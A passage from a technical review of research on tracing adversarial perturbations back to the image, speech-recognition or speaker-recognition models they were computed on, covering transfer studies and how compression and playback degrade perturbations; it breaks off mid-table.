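Two other image studies identified only the attack algorithm, but they help show which kind of evidence remains after the perturbation is estimated. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) attacked four architectures, but their classifier was not set up to distinguish them. It chose among five attacks and clean images, and scored 57.5 percent on CIFAR-10 when given only the attacked image.

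They then trained a network to reconstruct the clean image, and subtracted its output from the attacked image to estimate the perturbation. The reconstruction had to match the clean image in its pixels and in the features another network extracts, and an ordinary image classifier had to recognise the reconstruction's content. Given the attacked image and the estimate, the attack classifier scored 94.2 percent, the same as with the true perturbation. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 85.5 percent with the estimate and 95.7 percent with the true perturbation.

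For CW attacks under an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues recognised the attack algorithm in 96.6 percent of cases from the estimated perturbation and 98.6 percent from the true one. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding figures for recognising the victim's properties were 64.46 and 96.66 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different estimators, classifiers and CW settings, but it suggests that a denoiser can preserve the evidence of the algorithm while losing much of the evidence of the model. AdvEst's success with attack algorithms in speech therefore does not guarantee that it would work as well for victim models.

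*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* used a single ResNet50 as its victim, so it could not have inferred the victim model. Its contribution is a very simple way to estimate the perturbation, which is to take the difference between the attacked image and a JPEG-compressed copy. This gave 85.05 percent accuracy, compared with 54.84 percent for the attacked images themselves. The latter figure had a standard deviation of 15.62 points over four training runs, so the true benefit of seeing the perturbation could be considerably smaller or larger than these averages imply.

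### Picking one network out of 135

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues trained the parser on attacks against all five architectures, with architecture as one of the properties to infer. These are the CIFAR-10 results for PGD under an L∞ limit of 8/255 and for CW:

| Property | Guessing (%) | PGD, true δ (%) | PGD, estimate (%) | CW, true δ (%) | CW, estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 | 96.13 | 84.58 | 97.30 | 64.11 |
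| Kernel size | 33 | 97.55 | 88.18 | 98.13 | 69.81 |
| Activation function | 33 | 95.26 | 85.04 | 94.84 | 58.77 |
| Sparsity | 33 | 79.99 | 63.92 | 85.28 | 47.53 |
| All four correct | 0.7 | 73.11 | 46.05 | 79.29 | 19.44 |

Getting all four properties right means picking the correct network out of 135. For PGD under an L2 limit of 0.5, the parser did this for 96.89 percent of true perturbations. For estimated CW perturbations, it did so for 19.44 percent, which is about 26 times the rate of guessing but too low for an investigator to rely on.

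Sparsity was the hardest property to infer in every test. Yao and colleagues made a network sparse by removing its smallest weights, which may change its gradients less than using a different kernel or activation function does. An investigator would face a similar difficulty in identifying a compressed version of a public speech model.

The errors also tend to occur together. If the four answers were right or wrong independently, all four would be right for about 12.5 percent of estimated CW perturbations, but the actual figure is 19.44 percent. Evidently some images yield a good estimate and reveal most of the properties, while others reveal almost nothing. An investigator with several attacked files from the same source might therefore be better off relying on the clearest few.

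### New architectures

As in the speech experiment, each design apparently had one trained network, and the training data included attacks on every network used in these tests. The parser may therefore have learned to recognise 135 individual networks rather than how a 5 × 5 kernel affects perturbations in general.

Yao and colleagues trained the parser on attacks against one architecture, and its accuracy fell rapidly when they tested it on attacks against another with the same kernel sizes, activation functions and sparsity levels. If a given kernel size produced the same pattern in every perturbation, the parser should have detected it in attacks on the new architecture too. Adding the other architectures to the training data restored accuracy, but the parser was then no longer being tested on unseen architectures.

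The parser may have learned how kernel size affects ResNet9s in general, so the failure does not prove that it merely memorised networks. A first check could use the existing attacks. It would leave a single combination out of training, such as tanh with a kernel size of 5 and a sparsity of 37.5 percent, and test whether the parser still recovers those three values after learning each of them from other networks. A second check would train each combination more than once, as with the speaker networks. Without such tests, the results are best read as closed-set identification of known networks.

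### New attacks and sturdier victims

A parser trained on one attack type works on some others. Yao and colleagues found three groups within which it carries over:

- attacks under an L∞ limit: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack
- attacks under an L2 limit: CW, PGD and AutoAttack
- attacks that estimate gradients from queries: NES and ZO-signSGD

Accuracy was much lower between groups. The parser seems to learn the victim's gradient in the form that a particular kind of algorithm leaves it, for example as signs only or with the relative sizes intact. Training on a mix of PGD (under both limits), CW and ZO-signSGD improved accuracy on all attacks except SquareAttack. An investigator who doesn't know the algorithm could use a parser trained on such a mix, or identify the algorithm first, though a mistake there may cause errors in the next step.

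The settings of an attack matter less than its type. With PGD under an L∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy stayed between 93 and 96 percent when the training and test attacks used 10 to 80 steps. When the step sizes differed, the lowest accuracy was 88.95 percent. The strength ε had a greater effect, and the parser did better the closer the training and test strengths were.

An attacker who relies on a surrogate might use an algorithm designed for transfer, and Yao and colleagues tested two of these. MI-FGSM accumulates gradients over successive steps, and DMI-FGSM also transforms the image at random before computing each gradient. Both are meant to keep a perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, which should also remove evidence of the surrogate. They lowered accuracy only slightly. With the true perturbation as input, accuracy was 94.33 percent for MI-FGSM and 90.93 percent for DMI-FGSM,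 compared with 95.07 percent for ordinary PGD.

Changing the victim had a larger effect. Yao and colleagues trained ResNet9 networks with *adversarial training*, which adds attacked images to the training data to make a network harder to fool. The properties of these networks were much harder to infer from attacks on them. A parser trained on attacks against ordinary networks also did poorly on attacks against adversarially trained ones, and vice versa.

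They suggest that hardened networks are difficult to parse because their gradients are small. Small gradients cannot fully explain the difficulty for FGSM or PGD under an L∞ limit, because these attacks ignore the gradient's scale. Perhaps adversarial training makes the gradients of different networks point in more similar directions, which would remove the evidence whichever attack algorithm was used. Comparing the cosines between hardened networks' gradients with those between ordinary networks' gradients would test this.

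### Transfer and confusion among 27 networks

According to the formula for gradient alignment, models should be hard to tell apart when attacks transfer easily between them. Yao and colleagues tested this on the 27 versions of ResNet9, using PGD under an L∞ limit. They measured how often attacks computed on each network fooled each of the others and compared these rates with the parser's confusion matrix.

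The two matrices have similar patterns. Attacks transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, and the parser often confused these networks. Attacks computed on ReLU networks transferred poorly to networks with tanh or ELU, and the parser rarely mistook a ReLU network for one of those. Overall, the parser still predicted the true source more often than any other network.

Yao and colleagues also compared the gradients directly for two pairs of networks. The gradients were more strongly correlated in the pair where attacks transferred easily and the parser had trouble telling the networks apart. This is the mechanism the theory predicts, but two chosen pairs are a small sample of the 351, and the paper doesn't give an overall correlation between transfer and confusion.

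Networks with tanh or ELU may be harder to fool, which could explain part of the pattern. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of an attack made directly on the target would help separate the two effects. This objection applies less to the sparsity result, since the networks there share an architecture, kernel size and activation function.

Yao and colleagues present the parser as a way to find the source of a transferred attack, and they also derive a defence from the relation between parsing and transfer. Sending a file to a second model does not alter the file or the parser's output, so transfer itself does not make the source harder to identify. But if only successful attacks attract attention, investigators will receive files that exploit weaknesses shared by the source and target models, and these files are likely to be the least distinctive.

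### A limit proved for linear models

No study seems to have repeated model parsing with other victim models, such as the transformer networks now common in image recognition, since Yao and colleagues last revised their work in 2024. The closest later work, *SHERLOC*, deals with much simpler models and shows why a perfect explanation of an attack may not identify its source.

*SHERLOC* describes an attacker by the model he believes he is attacking, the changes he can make, and his objective. For linear models, it proves that any choice of two of these is compatible with any observed attack, given a suitable third. Suppose the attacker's assumed model has gradient w, and a positive definite matrix C describes the penalty for changing the features. The best perturbation within a fixed limit on the total penalty then points in the direction C⁻¹w. A different gradient and penalty matrix can give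 the same direction, so the perturbation alone is not enough to identify which pair the attacker used.

In the experiments, the method received both the clean inputs and the attacks, and searched for an attacker who would have produced those attacks. On synthetic data, its reconstruction scores were at least 0.95, where 1 means a perfect match. However, its scores for recovering the attacker's model were between 0.02 and 0.40 for linear models, where 0 means no improvement on the initial guess and 1 means the same performance as knowing the true model. For polynomial models, whose gradients vary between inputs, these scores reached 0.72.

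Yao and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity by fixing the algorithm and size limit and using a short list of candidate models. An investigator who knows neither the algorithm nor the size limit has a harder problem than their accuracies suggest. Speech recognition networks are nonlinear, so several attacked recordings should narrow down the model more than one does, though the proof for linear models doesn't show by how much.

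### From small images to long recordings

The confusion matrix for speaker networks agrees with the main finding on images that similar designs are the hardest to tell apart. The groups of attacks found on images are a less certain guide to speech. They suggest that a speech classifier trained on FGSM would also work on PGD-L∞, and that one trained on CW-L2 would also work on PGD-L2. But in the recipe of Villalba and colleagues, PGD takes signed steps even under an L2 limit, so its L2 perturbations may resemble those of FGSM more than those of CW. Only a test on speech could settle which group they belong to.

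Recording length affects L∞ and L2 attacks differently. An L∞ attack can change every sample by ε regardless of length, so a longer recording provides more evidence of the same quality. Under a fixed L2 limit, the average change per sample shrinks as the recording gets longer. On Tiny-ImageNet, a fourfold increase in the number of values was enough to make the estimator no better than chance, and three seconds of speech have about 16 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Villalba and colleagues avoided this problem in their data by scaling their L2 limits to the length of the recording. A CW attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and so has no reason to scale it to length.

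Images in these datasets also have a fixed frame, so the strides of a convolutional network fall on the same pixels in every image, and a parser can learn which positions are informative. A recording may start at any point, and an attacker can trim it after computing the perturbation, so the audio frames used in the attack may not line up with the classifier's. Training the classifier on recordings with random offsets should make it less sensitive to this shift.

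The spectral front end is a more serious difference. In an image classifier, the first filters act directly on the pixels, so their width can affect how neighbouring values of δ vary together. In a typical speech model, a filter three frames wide acts on band energies spanning about 45 milliseconds, and the front end converts its gradient into filtered speech before the attack takes the signs. Kernel size may still be detectable after this, but the image results do not show that it is. RawNet3, the waveform-based network in AdvSV 2.0, is the closest counterpart to the image victims, so a classifier trained on that dataset could show whether a spectral front end makes victims harder to recognise.

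The classifier may also have a front end. Speech classifiers that use log filter-bank energies discard the signal's phase, and with it much of the pattern of signs that was informative in images. The filters of Goebel and colleagues had a comparable effect, making the attack algorithm easier to identify but the victim model harder. If the speaker experiment used log filter-bank energies, as its borrowed architecture suggests, a classifier that works on the waveform might identify victims more accurately.

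Finally, the difficulty of inferring victim model properties from faint image perturbations does not translate directly to audio. The CW perturbations on CIFAR-10 are very roughly 30 to 40 decibels below the image, and the small parser could infer almost nothing from the attacked images. Many successful speech attacks are at least as faint relative to the speech, yet the classifier of Joshi and colleagues, probably working on whole recordings, did far better than guessing. It was much larger than the parser, and pauses in the speech may have helped it. Testing it separately on the pauses and on the speech would show how much the pauses helped.

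## What attack transfer between speech models implies for attribution

Many studies have measured how a perturbation made to attack one speech model affects another. Their results don't show whether someone could identify the first model from the perturbation.

These studies are still useful as indirect evidence, because in Yao and colleagues' image experiment, networks vulnerable to the same attacks were also hard to tell apart. If speech models behave the same way, published transfer rates are a rough guide to which models a classifier would confuse.

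### How far transfer can stand in for attribution

Low transfer suggests that a perturbation is specific to its victim model, but it does not prove that the perturbation contains information that could identify that model. If an attacker stops as soon as the victim errs, the perturbation barely fools the victim and may fail on any other model. If the attacker found it by random search, it may also contain very little information about the victim.

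High transfer is also ambiguous, because a large perturbation can transfer between models with very different gradients. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation five times as large as a direct attack requires will succeed on a model whose gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the victim's. Two such gradients would be easy to tell apart with a good copy of the perturbation δ.

How the attacker builds the perturbation also affects transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), a survey with its own experiments, argues that the perturbation's robustness may matter more to transfer than any similarity between the models in architecture, settings or training data.

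How well an attack transfers also depends on the target's defences. *TransferBreaker* measures damage by the *word error rate* (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, and can exceed 100 percent. Attacks computed on a public model caused an average WER of 92.6 percent, which fell to 27.8 percent after the targets were retrained to resist them. The retraining didn't change the attacks, so it cannot have made their source any easier to identify.

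Targeted transfer rates are better for comparing similar models, and untargeted rates for comparing dissimilar ones. An untargeted attack can succeed on models that have little in common because it only has to cause a wrong transcript, while a targeted attack has to produce particular words and can fail even between closely related models.

### Transfer between speaker models

*Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Speaker Embedding Models for Voice Privacy Protection*, a 2025 conference paper by Nakamura, Takahashi and Nakashika, examines perturbations as a way to protect speakers from being identified. The researchers attacked 100 recordings by 10 speakers with untargeted iterative FGSM, changing each sample by at most 0.001. The victims were ECAPA-TDNN, the older and simpler x-vector network, and MelStyleEncoder, which comes from a speech synthesiser and captures speaking style.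 A fourth network, TitaNet, served only as a target. The table gives the share of speakers that each network still identified correctly after 100 attack steps.

| Attack computed on | x-vector (%) | ECAPA-TDNN (%) | MelStyleEncoder (%) | TitaNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98 | 99 | 76 | 99 |
| x-vector | 5 | 32 | 53 | 51 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 75 | 14 | 57 | 97 |
| MelStyleEncoder | 86 | 96 | 11 | 97 |

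Attacks computed on x-vector did far more damage to ECAPA-TDNN than attacks computed on ECAPA-TDNN did to x-vector. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that x-vector's larger embedding (512 numbers against 192) represents voices more generally. They also suggest that its simple layers respond to basic patterns that every speaker network has to process, while attacks on ECAPA-TDNN may exploit components that x-vector lacks. They did not test either explanation.

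Attacks made against x-vector transferred to ECAPA-TDNN better than the reverse, but only after the first 20 steps. At step 20, ECAPA-TDNN still identified 89 percent of speakers under x-vector attacks, and x-vector identified 85 percent under ECAPA-TDNN attacks. By step 100, these figures had fallen to 32 and 75 percent. The x-vector attacks also degraded the sound more, although both attacks had the same limit per sample, so they probably contained more energy. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from a difference in loudness, which is poor evidence of whether the two networks' perturbations look alike.

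Attack transfer is measured in each direction, but telling two models apart is a single task, so it makes sense to average the two transfer results. The average drop in accuracy is 45 points between x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN, about 18 between x-vector and MelStyleEncoder, and 11 between ECAPA-TDNN and MelStyleEncoder. If more transfer makes attribution harder, x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN should be the hardest pair to tell apart. The order of the other two pairs is uncertain because the results come from only 10 speakers and one trained copy of each network.

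### Why targeted attacks on speech recognisers often fail elsewhere

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, notes that most attack papers did not test transfer, and that those that did mostly reported failure. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They started with the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, but targeted transfer was 0 percent whatever they changed, so they built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken numbers one to nine.

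Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies of a speech recogniser with the same architecture, data, settings and random seed. The copies still differed slightly, presumably because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. They computed 4,050 targeted attacks on the copies and tested each one on the other four. They then repeated the experiment, changing one thing about the recogniser or its data each time.

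| Change | Targeted transfer between copies (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 19 |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 60 |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88 |
| One label for the recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99 |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19 |
| Sequences of four numbers | 4 |

The copies differed only in their weights, so the 42 percent figure suggests that weights alone affect whether a perturbation transfers. But the other figures show how much transfer also depends on the task. An attack on a four-number sequence succeeds only if the second model outputs all four chosen numbers. If each number transferred independently, a 4 percent success rate for the sequence would correspond to about 45 percent per number, close to the 42 percent for single numbers. The perturbations for long sequences may therefore be no more specific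 to their victim than those for single numbers.

The 99 percent figure is most relevant to speaker recognition, where a network also gives one answer for a whole recording. Abdullah and colleagues say this is why targeted attacks transfer between speaker models that ignore the words spoken. If the figure carried over, two training runs of one speaker design would be hard to distinguish. But the figure may well be too high, because the attack had no fixed size limit and the researchers kept only perturbations for which the victim's confidence in the false label exceeded 99 percent.

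### Shared pretrained encoders

Many newer recognisers start from an encoder trained on large amounts of speech without transcripts, a method called *self-supervised pretraining*. Developers then fine-tune the encoder on transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that targeted attacks transfer much better between such models.

Olivier and colleagues computed 85 attacks on two speech models together, Wav2Vec2-Large and HuBERT-Large, with the speech on average 30 decibels louder than the perturbation. They used a third model, Data2Vec-Base, only to choose which intermediate version of each perturbation to keep. They then tested the attacks on 12 other recognisers. They measured targeted success as roughly the share of the attacker's chosen words that the model transcribed, so an attack that partly succeeds gets partial credit.

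| Models | Targeted success (%) | Untargeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-Large and HuBERT-Large, the victims | 87–88 | 100 |
| Data2Vec-Base, used for selection | 63 | 100 |
| Six models pretrained on similar speech | 50–81 | 100 |
| Two models pretrained on partly or wholly different speech | 20–22 | 100 |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8 | 63–91 |

Untargeted attacks succeed 100 percent of the time on all the pretrained models, so their success rate can't be used to compare the models. Targeted success rates differ by pretraining data. Olivier and colleagues propose that a targeted attack transfers between two models only if they have learned largely the same features, and that self-supervised training makes this more likely.

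Olivier and colleagues also tested the effect of sharing the encoder itself by attacking three recognisers built on the same pretrained Wav2Vec2-Base encoder and fine-tuned on different amounts of transcribed speech. The next table gives targeted success by characters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences match in roughly 15 to 20 percent of their characters, so only rates above 20 percent indicate even partial success.

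| Transcribed speech used to fine-tune the victim | On the victim (%) | On the other two with the same encoder (%) | On two with other pretrained encoders (%) | On two trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 96 | 43 and 69 | 45 and 29 | 8 and 8 |
| 10 hours | 99 | 64 and 81 | 13 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 hour | 99 | 53 and 73 | 8 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

Attacks on the two lightly tuned models worked on models with the same encoder and almost nowhere else. These perturbations seem to be more specific to the encoder than to the finished recogniser, so a classifier might correctly identify the encoder but not which model built on it the attacker used. The pattern is weaker for the model tuned on 960 hours. Attacks on it were tested on two models with the same encoder, and on one of them they worked no better than on a model with a different encoder.

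*TransferBreaker* finds the same problem with untargeted attacks on larger models. Perturbations computed on public models, including the widely used recogniser Whisper, raised the average WER of fine-tuned versions of those models from 16.4 to 92.6 percent in tests covering Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacks still worked on models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

This matters to a company that has fine-tuned Whisper on private data and finds an attack against its system. A classifier that can only narrow the source to Whisper or a descendant cannot show whether the attacker used the public model or a leaked copy of the company's version. An exact copy of δ might still settle the question, because the two models' gradients could differ in ways that a WER near 100 percent does not reveal.

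Transfer is weaker between models with different designs. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate untargeted perturbations for three-second stretches of live speech. When they trained it on Wav2Vec2, its perturbations raised HuBERT's WER from about 2 to 11.3 percent on average. Training it on HuBERT and attacking Wav2Vec2 gave a WER of 8.4 percent. The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small, which had a WER of 4.4 percent, compared with about 4 percent on clean speech.

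Whisper turns sound into features differently from the other two, which should make its perturbations recognisable. But Xie and colleagues also point out that Whisper can use surrounding words to correct a damaged passage. That would make an attack fail even if the gradients were similar, so the low WER alone is only weak evidence that the two kinds of model are easy to tell apart.

The direction of the asymmetry is also unreliable. Xie and colleagues, using untargeted attacks from a generator, got stronger transfer from Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT. Olivier and colleagues, using targeted attacks computed for each recording, got stronger transfer from HuBERT to Wav2Vec2 (72 against 49 percent of characters) with large versions of both models pretrained on the same data. The better surrogate therefore apparently depends on the attack. Any explanation based only on the two models' training, including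 Xie and colleagues' own, has to account for this reversal.

### Running a recording through every candidate

Transfer tables also suggest a simple way to attribute an attack, by running the suspicious recording through each candidate model and naming the one it affects most. This requires neither δ nor the clean recording. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, the attacks that most affected each of the three victim models were the ones computed on it. The same is true of the 11 models that Olivier and colleagues used one at a time as victims.

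These are averages over many recordings, and there seems to be no published test of how often the method would be right for a single speech recording. The method would work best for targeted attacks on speech recognisers. Even if the investigator does not know what text the attacker wanted, the victim model's transcript should contain a fluent sentence the speaker never said. Less closely related models would produce fragments of that sentence or ordinary errors.

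The method has three weaknesses. A fragile model may react strongly to every attack, so investigators would have to compare its response with its usual response to attacks from other sources. Like any closed-set method, it works only if the victim model is among the candidates. It is also little help with untargeted attacks that defeat every candidate completely.

### Attacks designed to transfer

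An attacker who relies on a surrogate wants a perturbation that exploits features many models share. In *Time Shuffle* (2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues looked for such features by cutting recordings into short pieces and reordering them. Many speech models still gave mostly correct answers, which suggests that they rely heavily on brief local patterns. Deng and colleagues therefore designed an untargeted attack that concentrates on these patterns, and compared it with iterative FGSM on nine models for three tasks.

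| Task and measure | Surrogate: ordinary attack | Surrogate: new attack | Unseen models: ordinary attack | Unseen models: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, WER (%), higher is stronger | 144 | 170 | 12 and 16 | 25 and 26 |
| Speaker verification, cosine similarity to the original voice, lower is stronger | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.65 and 0.67 | 0.59 and 0.61 |
| Keyword spotting, errors (%), higher is stronger | 100 | 100 | 43 and 50 | 56 and 59 |

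The new attack transferred better in every case, but it still worked much better on the surrogate than on unseen models. In speech recognition and speaker verification, it also became stronger on the surrogate. A perturbation can evidently gain more general features without losing those specific to its victim model. This fits the image results, where attacks designed to transfer were only slightly harder to trace. Testing this on speech would require training a classifier on ordinary attacks and applying it to attacks designed to transfer.

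The vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* raises a different problem, because several networks shape the altered recording: the encoder WavLM-Large, the vocoder HiFi-GAN and the surrogate, Whisper-small. The result is

x' = V(E(x) + d)

where E is the encoder, V is the vocoder and d is the change to the features. The WER was 75.4 percent on Whisper-small, 53.0 percent on Whisper-large, 42.1 percent on a Wav2Vec2 recogniser and 39.8 percent on a HuBERT one. Attacks that altered the waveform directly mostly transferred poorly to the last two.

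Whisper-small is the victim model by the definition used so far, because its errors determine d. But the vocoder generates every sample of x', and would do so even if d were zero. When the objective omitted the part that attacks the recogniser, the WER was only 6.6 percent, compared with 4.75 percent for clean speech. A recording rebuilt this way would be almost harmless to the recogniser but would still carry any marks the vocoder leaves.

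A classifier trained on these attacks would probably learn to recognise the vocoder first. That could help an investigator reconstruct the attacker's tools, but innocent audio made with the same vocoder would carry the same marks. The encoder could also leave evidence through the features it discards. Only d depends on the recogniser, and both the vocoder and the limits on sound quality restrict how that evidence reaches the waveform.

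To separate these sources, researchers could attack several recognisers through the same encoder and vocoder, and also pass clean recordings through both without an attack. Any information identifying the recogniser would then have to come from d. They should subtract V(E(x)), rather than the original recording x, from the attacked recording x', because x' − x also includes the changes made by ordinary reconstruction.

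Some attacks have no victim network to find. Abdullah and colleagues describe *signal-processing attacks*, which alter a recording so that the front end extracts misleading features from it. These attacks transfer well because many recognisers extract features in similar ways. At best, tracing one would reveal the kind of front end the attacker targeted.

### Perturbations for several models or for any recording

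The attack that Olivier and colleagues computed on two models together shows how difficult it can be to define the victim model. They used the gradients of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT to compute the perturbation. They used Data2Vec only to choose among at most 10,000 intermediate versions, which can add no more than about 13 bits of information. HuBERT-XLarge was not used, yet its output matched the attacker's text more closely than Data2Vec's did (81 against 63 percent). An investigator who ranked models by the damage they suffered would therefore put HuBERT-XLarge above Data2Vec.

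Attribution methods for *ensemble attacks*, which are crafted against several models at once, should be able to return several victim models, or none. They also need training examples with several victims, such as the three-network attacks in AdvSV 2.0. Researchers could train a classifier on attacks against some groups of networks and test whether it recognises the members of a new group.

A *universal perturbation* is a single δ that an attacker computes in advance and adds to any recording. Xie and colleagues computed one on Wav2Vec2. It raised the WER to about 13 percent on Wav2Vec2, 8.5 percent on HuBERT and 4.6 percent on Whisper-small. Not counting the errors on clean speech, its effect on HuBERT was about 58 percent of its effect on Wav2Vec2. For the perturbations that their generator made for individual recordings, the figure was about 48 percent. The universal perturbation may thus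 be slightly less specific to its victim, which seems plausible because it can't exploit the details of any one recording.

However, reusing a universal perturbation makes it easier to recover. At the 20-decibel ratio in this study, the speech has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation. If an investigator averages 100 recordings with the same perturbation in the same position, the unrelated speech shrinks by a factor of about ten, to the same level as the perturbation. With 10,000 recordings, the speech would be ten times weaker than the perturbation. The attacks in the study vary in loudness between recordings, so the average would need suitable weights.

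An investigator could link recordings that contain the same universal perturbation even without knowing the victim model. Identifying the model would reveal less about the attacker than in other cases, because the attacker might have downloaded a ready-made perturbation and never run the model.

### Predictions for pairs of speech models

If transfer reflects how similar two models' perturbations are, the studies lead to the following predictions, none of which seems to have been tested with a classifier.

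| Pair of victim models | Expected difficulty of telling them apart | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A public recogniser and a fine-tuned descendant | Very hard | Strong untargeted transfer in *TransferBreaker* |
| Two lightly tuned recognisers with the same encoder | Hard | 53 to 81 percent targeted transfer in Olivier and colleagues |
| Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT pretrained on the same speech | Moderate to hard | 49 and 72 percent targeted transfer in Olivier and colleagues |
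| Wav2Vec2 and Whisper | Easy | Almost no untargeted transfer in Xie and colleagues, and different front ends |
| Two Wav2Vec2 recognisers trained from scratch | Easy to moderate | 19 and 23 percent targeted transfer in Olivier and colleagues |
| x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN | Harder than either one against MelStyleEncoder | Average damage in Nakamura and colleagues |

Researchers could test the predictions for speech recognition with eight recognisers, chosen so that the 28 pairs include every relationship in the table. They would attack the same recordings on each model, using the same algorithm and signal-to-noise ratio, and keep both failed and successful attacks. They would run targeted and untargeted attacks separately.

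For each pair of models, they would measure three things: transfer in each direction, divided by the success of a direct attack on the target; the cosine between the two models' gradients on clean recordings; and the accuracy, against a 50% chance level, of a classifier that identifies which model produced a perturbation from the perturbation alone. A classifier for speaker models could use AdvSV 2.0 in the same way, although its four networks give only six pairs.

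If similar gradients link transfer to attribution, the classifier's accuracy should fall as the cosine similarity between two models' gradients rises. Transfer should predict that accuracy less well than cosine similarity does, because transfer also depends on how easily the target model is fooled. The clearest evidence against inferring from failed transfer that an attack carries a detectable trace of its victim would be a pair of models with almost no transfer but a classifier accuracy near 50 percent, which is chance.

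## What compression, playback and denoising leave of the perturbation

The bank's fraud team would not have the file that the attacker's computer produced. If he held a loudspeaker to a phone, the team would have

y = C( h ∗ (x + δ) + n )

Here h is the combined response of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, n is the background noise, and C is the codec that compresses the call. The symbol ∗ denotes convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones. An attacker who feeds the file directly into an internet call avoids h and n but not C.

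Compression, playback and denoising can each stop the attack from working and make it harder to tell which model the perturbation δ came from. Either effect can occur without the other, because the attack works as long as y still pushes the target system over its threshold, while attribution depends on the fine structure of δ.

### How each step changes the perturbation

A traditional phone line cuts off everything above about 4 kHz, which is the upper half of a 16 kHz recording's spectrum. This should remove less than half of the evidence, because mel bands are narrower at low frequencies and about 60 of 80 lie below 4 kHz. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026), perturbations added directly to the waveform had 70.1 percent of their energy below 4 kHz. The filter also mixes neighbouring samples, so an FGSM perturbation no longer changes every sample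 by exactly ε. Investigators who know the filter and have the candidate models can apply the same filter to each candidate's perturbation before comparing.

A codec such as MP3 is harder to allow for because it rounds the frequency coefficients of short stretches of sound, most coarsely where a listener would notice least. An attacker who hides δ where the ear is insensitive therefore puts it where the rounding is coarsest. Where the codec rounds everything to zero, δ is lost completely. Elsewhere, suppose the codec rounds to multiples of s, the speech coefficients are spread over many steps, and δ shifts each coefficient by a much smaller amount d. Each rounded value then jumps by a whole step with probability d/s and otherwise stays the same. The average shift is preserved, but it is concentrated in a few large jumps, so the cosine between the shifts before and after rounding is √(d/s),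 or 0.14 if d is a fiftieth of s.

Roh and colleagues measured this cosine for the Opus codec at 16 kilobits per second and found about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz. But the original sound in these attacks was only 5.8 decibels louder than the perturbation, and the rounding formula suggests that a codec would preserve much less of a quieter perturbation.

*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that MP3 compression raised the estimated signal-to-noise ratio of attacked speech, so the compression apparently removed more of the perturbation than of the speech. Recognition improved but remained worse than on clean speech.

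Neural codecs are probably worse for attribution than conventional codecs such as MP3 and Opus. They encode speech as entries from learned codebooks and generate a new waveform from them, so the difference between the output and the original recording consists largely of the codec's own errors. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found that neural codecs also weaken attacks more. PGD attacks raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3 to 38.5 percent. MP3 and Opus at very low bit rates reduced it to about 19 percent, and three neural codecs reduced it to between 9 and 11 percent. For wav2vec 2.0, however, MP3 raised the error rate on attacked speech from 10.1 to 17.5 percent, presumably because such heavy compression damages the speech itself. The error rate after compression therefore doesn't show how much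 of the perturbation is left.

Playback turns the perturbation δ into h ∗ δ, where h is the combined impulse response of the loudspeaker, room and microphone. Echo in an ordinary room can last several hundred milliseconds, long enough to blur the ripples of 20 to 80 milliseconds that strided networks may leave. Investigators who knew h could apply it to each candidate's perturbation, as with the phone filter, but they would usually have to estimate it from the speech. Loudspeakers also add nonlinear distortion, which convolution with h can't reproduce.

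The clocks of the playing and recording devices also differ slightly. If they differ by 50 parts per million, the recording drifts by 2.4 samples over three seconds of speech. This would hardly affect a speech model that works on 25-millisecond frames, so the attack could still succeed, but a sample-by-sample comparison would fail until investigators corrected the drift.

Several of the earlier attacks that Roh and colleagues review include room echo, equipment and background noise in the optimisation so that the perturbation survives playback. The resulting perturbation depends on the simulated rooms as well as the victim model, which may make the victim harder to recognise. AdvSV 2.0 includes attacks with and without playback, so researchers could measure how much playback affects attribution by training a victim classifier on the files without playback and testing it on those with playback.

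### Compression and attacks on speaker recognition

The broadest measurements for speaker recognition come from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They attacked a system that chose among ten speakers using i-vectors, an older kind of voice embedding computed by a statistical model instead of a neural network. They passed the attacked recordings through 22 transformations, one at a time. The table covers some of these transformations and shows how often the system named the right speaker when the attacker had not allowed for the transformation.

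| Transformation | No attack (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | CW-L2, lowest confidence (%) | CW-L2, highest confidence (%) | FakeBob (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Opus | 88.6 | 23.3 | 84.0 | 31.5 | 87.5 |
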